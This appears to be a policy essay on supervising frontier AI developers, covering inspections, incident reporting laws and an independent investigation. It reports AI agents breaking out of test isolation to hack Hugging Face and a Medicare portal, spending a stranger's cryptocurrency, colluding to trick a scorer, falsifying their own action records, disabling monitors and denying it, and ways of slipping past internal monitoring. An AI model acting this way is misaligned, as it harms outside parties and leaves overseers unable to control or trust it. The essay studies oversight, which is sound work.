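# Unannounced inspections and incident monitoring in the supervision of frontier AI developers

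## What it means to supervise a frontier AI developer

Supervision of frontier AI developers is ongoing oversight by public officials of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The officials can obtain information that a company does not publish, and they have some discretion in how they respond to it. Governments have long supervised banks and nuclear plants this way, but supervision of AI companies is new and, in many places, only proposed. The contested powers are those to visit company premises (sometimes without notice), question staff, monitor large training runs and investigate accidents.

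Only a few companies develop frontier AI. The legal scholar Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples, and the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number of American companies at the frontier at three to six. Laws usually identify them by their revenue and the amount of computation they use in training. Cost keeps the group small. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that governments commissioned.

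### How a model is made

A developer first gathers and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. It then pretrains a neural network, which learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad abilities, but the developer has not yet adapted it to any particular use.

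Developers then adapt the model through further training, often called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. They typically alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Since early 2025, more of the gains in ability have come from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer while they work, than from making models larger. So a model can change a great deal after its largest training run ends.

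The developer then combines the model with other software, such as content filters and tools for web access, and puts it into use. This use may be external, by customers or the public, or internal, by the developer's own staff in research and operations. Internal use sometimes begins long before release, and sometimes no release is planned.

The internal version of a model can differ a good deal from the one customers use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which never refuse a request, because researchers get more out of them. An internal system may also read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and launch training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that Anthropic's staff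 used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, and that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex. A misaligned or compromised model with this kind of access could tamper with safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successor.

A regulator who first examines a model at release sees a version with its safeguards on. By then, a less restricted version may already have been in use on the company's own systems.

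### The gap in oversight of internal use

The laws that govern frontier developers only partly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice (which spells out how developers can comply with the Act), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three recurring weaknesses.

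One difficulty is how far the laws cover models used only inside the company. The EU Act exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but its definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use, so the line between exempt research and regulated operation is unclear. The California and New York laws explicitly address internal use, requiring an assessment before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. The federal bill would forbid non-compliant deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally.

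Reports can also lag behind the system they describe. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then adjusts it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be considerably more capable. If the company judges each change immaterial on its own, it has no duty to report yet. The quarterly summary that California and New York require will eventually come due, but the system will have changed again by then.

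The last weakness, and probably the most important for supervision, is that officials lack information about internal use. A product on the market attracts users, researchers and journalists, whose findings reach officials. Internal use produces almost no such findings. The facts above about Mythos and Codex are public because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish them. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking the summaries independently. In the EU, a company owes detailed reports on a model when it places the model on the market; for a purely internal model, officials mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself, but they would have to know whom to ask. New York's registration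 duty helps with that, though it identifies only the developers, not their internal systems.

Kwon and Casper read legal texts and did not study what companies do under them. Their comparison shows that a developer could run a powerful internal system while officials knew little about it beyond the developer's own account. How often this happens is hard to determine from outside, because outsiders also have little information beyond that account.

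### How supervision differs from rules, licences, tests and audits

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. A bank supervisor can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level without first opening a formal investigation. It can then respond with anything from informal advice to a demand that the bank change a practice, a delay to a product launch or formal enforcement. Neither the powers nor the discretion is much use without the other. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* observes that officials with access but no power to respond would only be well-informed spectators. Gathering information also requires discretion, because officials must choose which documents to ask for.

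Wills would start with a statute that bans companies from, for instance, training a model with more than a set amount of computation unless they submit to supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their safety measures and test results, and supervisors would ask about anything that looked worrying. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, order modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills grants that many of the gravest risks are speculative and sees this as a reason for supervision, because officials can watch and learn before anyone writes rigid rules. But under the demanding test in the full article, supervision is appropriate only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision could achieve it, and the goal matters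 enough to outweigh the danger of giving civil servants so much discretion.

The company keeps primary responsibility for managing its risks. Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes bank supervision as shared risk management, in which banks handle front-line risk and the government never gives up control of the remaining risk. Supervisors first look at whether the firm manages its risks well, and examine the data themselves when the firm's answers seem inadequate or misleading. At an AI developer, they might try to replicate a surprising result from a safety test.

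Ordinary inspection is narrower than supervision. A building inspector compares the wiring with the code and passes or fails it. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026) treats much of what bank examiners do as this sort of rule enforcement, and sees the distinctive work of supervision as spotting conduct that satisfies a rule but defeats its purpose. The standard example concerns capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must hold against losses, with more required for riskier assets. Under the first international capital rules, a credit line of up to one year carried a risk weight of zero, and a longer one carried 50%. Banks responded by writing a high percentage of their credit lines for just under a year. They broke no rule, but they now ran more risk than the rule-makers had allowed for. Two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported the practice,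 which the public could not see.

A similar problem could arise in AI. If a law requires a new risk assessment after every material change to a model, a developer can make its changes in steps that are each immaterial. An inspector with a checklist will find nothing wrong, but a supervisor can ask whether the steps together amount to a material change.

The comparison with banking is also imperfect, because bank supervisors have detailed rules to work from. US bank regulations fill half a dozen volumes and, according to Tarullo, already reflect a decision about how much risk society will accept, which supervisors must stop banks from undermining. Where no rules exist, supervisors have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, as American bank examiners in effect did in the 1960s. Frontier AI looks more like the 1960s case. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues,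 2024) accepts this and recommends that governments begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and move towards specific rules over time. This advice rests on several assumptions, including that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. The paper acknowledges that anyone who disputes the assumptions may do better with more rules.

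A licensing decision comes before an activity, as when a medicines regulator decides whether a drug may be sold. A licence can be a supervisor's strongest power, and Wills's scheme includes one, but an office that only grants permits is not supervising anyone. Product testing examines one version of a model at one time, whereas supervision applies to the company and so covers models it never releases. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI statutes in general should work this way, covering large developers rather than particular models or uses.

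The United States has chosen private audit for now. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each company is to set up internal controls, engage an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The White House has since announced that the companies will hire the auditors by 31 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Such an auditor may see a great deal, but the company hires it, its findings go to the company's own board, and it cannot order the company to change anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open that these steps may later become law.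 Critics such as the computer scientist Robin Jia doubt that self-policing deserves so much faith.

### Early history: the proposals of 2023

The idea of inspecting AI developers entered policy debate in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a new agency to license the development of large models. On 22 May, according to Quartz, Altman and two co-founders published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out a scheme for national regulators. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent harm from a model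 once it is in use, and that models spread fast through open release, copying or theft. It therefore proposed three building blocks: safety standards, ways for regulators to see into development, and means of securing compliance. To secure compliance, it considered a supervisory authority that could demand information, conduct site investigations and require audits, along with a duty on companies to report serious accidents. It reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and suggested that it might be excessive for the models of the day. It also noted that internal use before release already blurred the line between development and deployment. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework for licensing by an independent oversight body, which Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) summarises. According to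 Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, that body would have had authority to audit companies seeking licences.

### The tools and the argument for them

Most current proposals rely on four tools. The first is a visit, in which officials with a right of access examine a developer's premises, systems and records. Visits may be scheduled, unannounced, or prompted by a complaint or an incident. Officials also interview staff, from executives to the researchers who run the safety tests. They track training runs by finding out which large runs are planned or under way, how much computation each uses and what the developer finds as it proceeds. Finally, they monitor incidents by collecting reports of serious harm, failed safeguards and near misses, and investigating the worst of them. Some regulators of banks and nuclear plants go further and station staff on site permanently.

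The argument for giving a regulator these tools has five premises.

1. **Developing a model can cause severe harm before release.** Someone might steal the model, or it might do damage while the company tests it or uses it internally, a worry that the hacking incidents disclosed in 2026 have sharpened.
2. **Developers' own reports are not enough.** A company may have reasons to shade its account, and an honest summary can still omit the detail that matters.
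3. **Visits, interviews and the tracking of training runs reveal what is missing from those reports.** It does not suffice that the reports are poor; the tools have to yield something better.
4. **A regulator can lawfully and competently obtain and use that information.** This takes legal powers that survive a challenge in court, staff who understand what they are looking at, and the security to keep it from leaking.
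5. **The cost is smaller than the harm prevented.** Costs include delay, public money, leaked secrets and abuse of the powers, and all of them have to be set against harms whose probability nobody knows well.

The argument depends on all five premises, and people who reject different ones end up with different policies. Someone who rejects the first can be content with testing models at release, while someone who rejects the second will think disclosure laws are enough. Someone who accepts the first three could still prefer private auditors, believing that governments cannot hire the necessary experts. The third premise also has to hold for each tool separately, since interviews might be revealing and surprise visits nearly useless, or the other way round.

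## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Most of what outsiders know about accidents in AI development comes from the developers. In 2026 they disclosed enough accidents to test the first two premises of the argument for supervision, which are that developing a model can cause severe harm before release and that developers' own reports are not enough. The test depends on what counts as an incident, which the laws define differently.

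### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or a safeguard fails. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened. These categories overlap. For example, a safeguard failure that could have caused serious harm but did not is both an incident and a near miss.

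The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, separates incidents from hazards by whether harm occurred. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes that event as an incident because users lost data. OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026) classes a research finding as a hazard because harm was plausible but had not occurred. This scheme puts near misses in the same category as laboratory results, which is awkward for a regulator because a near miss has a date, logs and a cause to investigate.

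A model under test might reach the internet even though its developer meant to block access, and do nothing there. Because the isolation failed, this is a near miss and, in the broad sense, an incident, but hardly any law requires a report of it. It is probably among the most useful warnings a developer can get, since the next model to get out may cause harm.

A breach that the developer finds months later is an incident under any definition, but it is harder to decide when the reporting deadline should start. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs has longer after a breach to report it than one that checks them every day.

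An agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that switches off a monitor is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One agent suppressed security alerts because it took an instruction about Slack messages to cover them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied it. OpenAI did not rate either case among its most severe. Both should still count as incidents, because a monitor is a safeguard and its absence can hide later failures. However, the test in California's law is deception, so the law might cover only the agent that denied what it had done.

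### What the laws require

The deadlines below for the EU Code, California and New York come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff. The Illinois entry comes from *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
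| EU Code of Practice (for companies that signed it) | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | European AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deceptive subversion of its developer's controls | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
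| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Broadly as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Certain safety incidents | State authorities | Deadline not confirmed |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. California's threshold for a reportable incident is high. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation.

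The EU Code covers the widest range of incidents and requires the most follow-up. The company must provide an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include a root cause analysis and the chain of events. However, the European Commission could enforce these duties only from August 2026, after most of the year's known incidents had happened.

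### The Hugging Face compromise and its warning signs

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with safeguards on. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agents then got into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

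OpenAI staff had seen parts of this weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, applied fixes and told its vendor about the flaw the next day. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to Hugging Face began on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders did not then know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

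OpenAI had much of the relevant information, but it was spread across teams, and nobody with authority put it together. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to files that agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

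OpenAI's account was incomplete, though it was long and often unflattering to the company. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had disclosed one part of that episode, but researchers who reviewed the new evidence thought the probing went beyond what the company had described. They saw no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI responded that it had disclosed the 13 May event, and it privately notified Hugging Face of the newly found activity.

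### The Medicare portal, Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's 19 cases

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal holds aggregate figures, not patient histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

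Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. It sent the notification to an email address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

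Four of Anthropic's Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and the fourth, which had happened in January, in September.

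By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four cases it added that month were all from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it. The list is a selection, so it can't be used to compute an incident rate. OpenAI described the first six cases it published under its new disclosure framework as an initial set, not a comprehensive account (Global News, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*).

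This record is strong evidence for the first premise on timing, but weaker evidence on severity. The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic breaches all happened during internal use or testing, so a regulator who examined only released products would not have anticipated any of them. Testing before release also seems riskier than release in one respect, because developers turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do. OpenAI believes its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face activity, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. However, nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the data losses were limited. The incidents establish that unreleased models can harm outsiders. It is still an extrapolation to say that the harm could be severe, but not a large one, because agents that could take over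 production servers at one company could presumably do so at a hospital.

### Which events the laws would have caught

California's SB 53 was in force all year but would have covered few of the incidents. They caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so only the law's deception category could apply. The Hugging Face case might fit it, because agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions during a test that measured hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that the behaviour did not materially raise catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach does not fit the category on the known facts, and neither, probably, do Anthropic's incidents, in which the company found no attempt at concealment.

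New York's RAISE Act does not apply until January. Its incident categories are close to California's, so if it had already been in force, it would mainly have brought the same few reports sooner. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of the largest developers, which could find events that incident reporting misses, but those audits have not begun.

The EU Code comes closest. A break-in at another company's production servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due around 25 July, four days after the company publicly disclosed the incident. The AI Office would have gained mostly from the follow-up reports. The Code could have made a real difference in the Medicare case, because a report counted from 12 August would have been due on 17 August,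 more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, not the Australian government. It is also doubtful whether the reporting duty covers an internal agent, given the weak coverage of purely internal models that Kwon and Casper found.

None of these laws clearly required anyone to report the warning signs that appeared in May and June. A warning then could still have helped, so this is discouraging for anyone who hopes incident reporting will prevent accidents. The compromise of 5 July might have counted as a serious breach under the Code, though it affected only OpenAI's own systems.

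### What self-reporting cannot do

A company can report only the incidents it notices, and they are hard to find among so many transcripts. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and found these, including a fourth incident, in August only because it was assembling records for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Better monitors will help somewhat, but one new kind that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the target as a simulation.

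The company must then classify what it has found. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about this and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. Honest classifications can also change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude believed that its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that the behaviour was misaligned. A regulator that closed the case on the basis of the July report would have recorded the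 wrong cause.

Disclosure is the last step, and companies have reasons to delay it. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. In the Medicare episode, a milder example, the company volunteered the information but sent it late and to the wrong inbox.

The second premise therefore holds, even without assuming bad faith. Most of the 2026 failures look like ordinary organisational ones, in which logs went unread and alerts went no further than the people on call. This only partly supports the case for supervision, because an official with full access to OpenAI's systems in June might also have read the 27 June alert and moved on. Outsiders could have added a second judgment about whether the test should continue, from someone with no stake in finishing it.

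### Who investigates, and with what evidence

An incident report should lead to an investigation. LaRoche points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. The EU Code does better because it includes a root cause analysis and a duty to keep documentation for at least five years. But the company still investigates itself, and the documentation need not include the raw transcripts, alerts and model versions that another investigator would need to check the analysis.

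Evidence of an AI incident is easy to lose. On 20 July OpenAI's responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding a whole cluster. That is good security practice, but it destroys any evidence that nobody has copied first. The agents may also have damaged evidence. Many had looked for ways to edit their own logs, and by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the agents' messages, agents had administrator access to the system that held them. A retention rule would therefore have to apply from the first sign of a serious failure and cover the alerts that staff dismissed. Ideally the logs would be stored where the agents could not reach them.

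After the incident, state attorneys general in the United States pressed OpenAI to preserve evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and others asked it to keep its documents. Australia set up a taskforce to examine, among other questions, whether anyone had committed an offence. The officials in both countries are investigating possible wrongdoing and have little background in why models behave as they do, and nobody had a standing duty to establish the technical cause.

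### METR and Redwood Research inside OpenAI

The closest thing to an independent accident investigation took place at OpenAI's invitation. The investigators were two staff from METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

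They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer. The attack grew out of that project and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made its record show a different action from the one it took, always on a small scale.

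The investigators had planned to spend two days on the investigation, and the additional days changed their findings. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. Until then, the investigators had thought that a name recurring throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. They then learned that it belonged to an agent that was organising much of the work.

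The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets, several of which OpenAI provided. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its response, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. These are roughly the questions a regulator would most want answered, and they include why nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

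OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published version. It limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets, while the private report had more than a hundred. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The three investigators could not read that much material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse most of it. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also could not rule out that it had lied to them.

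The investigators describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and the company kept inviting them back, so I would not read these limits as evidence of obstruction. But each extension required OpenAI's consent. Anthropic has since signed a broader agreement with METR, which also depends on the company's consent. It runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

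### How aviation does it

Aviation keeps accident investigation separate from regulation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the safety rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, including some to the regulator, whose own oversight may have contributed to the accident. It cannot fine anyone or ground a fleet. Under international rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. American law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

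The board can investigate without being invited. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes custody of them. Large aircraft must carry flight recorders that survive a crash. AI law has no equivalent of the preservation duty or the recorder requirement.

Near misses go through a different channel, which was created in response to a crash. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then started a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes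 to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Frontier AI in 2026 resembled aviation in 1974, when one airline's warning about a hazard did not reach the others. AI agents at more than one company improvised message boards to communicate with each other, and OpenAI's staff had seen one in May. Sending the other developers a short confidential notice would have taken little effort.

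AI incidents are likely to be harder to investigate than air accidents. A plane crash is publicly visible, whereas an AI incident may leave traces only in the developer's logs, so investigators would depend far more on the company's cooperation or on legal powers to demand records. Air accident investigators can also draw on decades of engineering knowledge about why aircraft fail, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the reasoning that led Mythos 5 astray, even after studying its own models with every tool it had.

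### Whether strict duties discourage candour

Critics of mandatory reporting worry that it will lead companies to disclose less. If any disclosure could lead to a subpoena, they argue, lawyers will advise staff to write less down and to classify events as less serious, and companies will stop inviting researchers in. Some evidence supports this worry. METR's investigators acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might deter developers from bringing in outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's technical advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings legally privileged.

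I think the worry matters for how the duty is designed, but it is a poor argument against having one. The pressure METR describes arises because access is voluntary, and an investigator with a statutory right of access would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Voluntary disclosure has also been inconsistent. The wiki episode and some others became public because outsiders found them.

California penalizes developers for failing to report an incident, so a developer that reports promptly is safer than one that keeps quiet. The state also exempts the reports from its public records law, which makes it less risky for developers to be frank. But it has nothing like NASA's channel for events below the reporting threshold, and most of the useful warnings of 2026 would have been events of that kind. A sensible scheme would require developers to report serious incidents, penalize concealment,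 and protect those who promptly report near misses from enforcement unless their conduct was deliberate or reckless.

Even that would transfer imperfectly, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, while there are so few frontier companies that a reader could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Confidentiality would have to rest on limits to how officials may use the report, and a company would have to trust those limits before courts had tested them. Individual employees are easier to protect than their employers. The team that saw agents on the internet in May could have filed a notice without naming anyone, and an official who received it could have asked OpenAI what it intended to do before the tests resumed.

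## What inspectors would examine and whom they would question

The third premise of the argument for supervision is that officials with a right of access would find what the companies' reports leave out. That depends on what the officials could examine, whom they could question, and how well they could check one kind of evidence against another.

### The parts of an inspection

During an inspection, officials may enter the premises, examine what is there, copy what they might need later, question staff, and seal evidence so that nobody can alter it before they have finished. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors at an AI developer could check whether the company runs only the code it has permission to run, whether it carries out the tests and safeguards it promised, and how seriously its staff take safety.

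Nuclear inspectors put numbered, tamper-evident seals on containers of nuclear material and check them on later visits. At an AI developer, sealing would usually mean ordering the company to stop deleting data. Under such an order in July, OpenAI's responders would have had to copy the compromised machines before wiping them.

A remote request for data is a weaker tool than an inspection because the company finds and selects the records. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides audits into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and a data request leaves the collecting to the company. METR's investigators had this problem at OpenAI, where their understanding changed after they received a larger and less selective set of transcripts.

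A scheduled audit can go as deep as an inspection, but its date and scope are agreed in advance, and the company usually pays for it. Testing a model through its public interface requires no cooperation from the company. Such tests can reveal a good deal about the version that customers use, but almost nothing about who reads the alerts inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes much stricter private audits, found that most outside evaluators still had only public-interface access in December 2025.

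Remote access to a developer's records is a borderline case of inspection. Suppose a regulator has a standing login to a developer's log store and pulls a month of records one night without warning. The officials chose the evidence themselves and the company had no chance to tidy it, so it makes sense to call this an inspection even though nobody entered a building. But it is an incomplete one, because if three days of logs are missing, the officials have nobody in front of them to ask why.

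Suppose officials inspect a developer's office in Dublin, but all the computers that matter are in Texas. If engineers work in the Dublin office, they can probably open the same dashboards as their colleagues in America, which would let the officials examine nearly everything from a desk. Whether the officials may lawfully copy data stored abroad is a separate question. If the office has only sales and legal staff, the officials will get only interviews and some documents. Inspectors therefore need the power to have someone log in, because the power to enter buildings is of little use on its own.

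### Systems, people and documents

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence inside a developer into infrastructure, personnel and documentation. The paper is about independent assessors whom a company agrees to host, but government inspectors would examine the same kinds of evidence.

Direct access to systems lets inspectors check whether a safeguard works as its designers intended. In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's internal agents. Because of a bug, the software missed subagents, which are agents that other agents launch. It also covered only traffic that it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and a small configuration change could disguise an agent's traffic as something else. Anthropic fixed that flaw within a day of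 hearing about it, according to Wiblin's (2026) video on METR's findings. METR thought that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The company could therefore have described its monitoring inaccurately in good faith.

Technical evidence misleads mostly when inspectors look at the wrong system or at incomplete records. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal tool. A list of the developer's models and of the computation each team uses helps inspectors see what else to inspect. Even when inspectors choose the right system, its records may be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity in the Hugging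 Face case was missing from the transcripts, because environments had reset or runs had ended early, and agents had falsified parts of what remained. Staff can help inspectors with this problem because they tend to know which records are unreliable.

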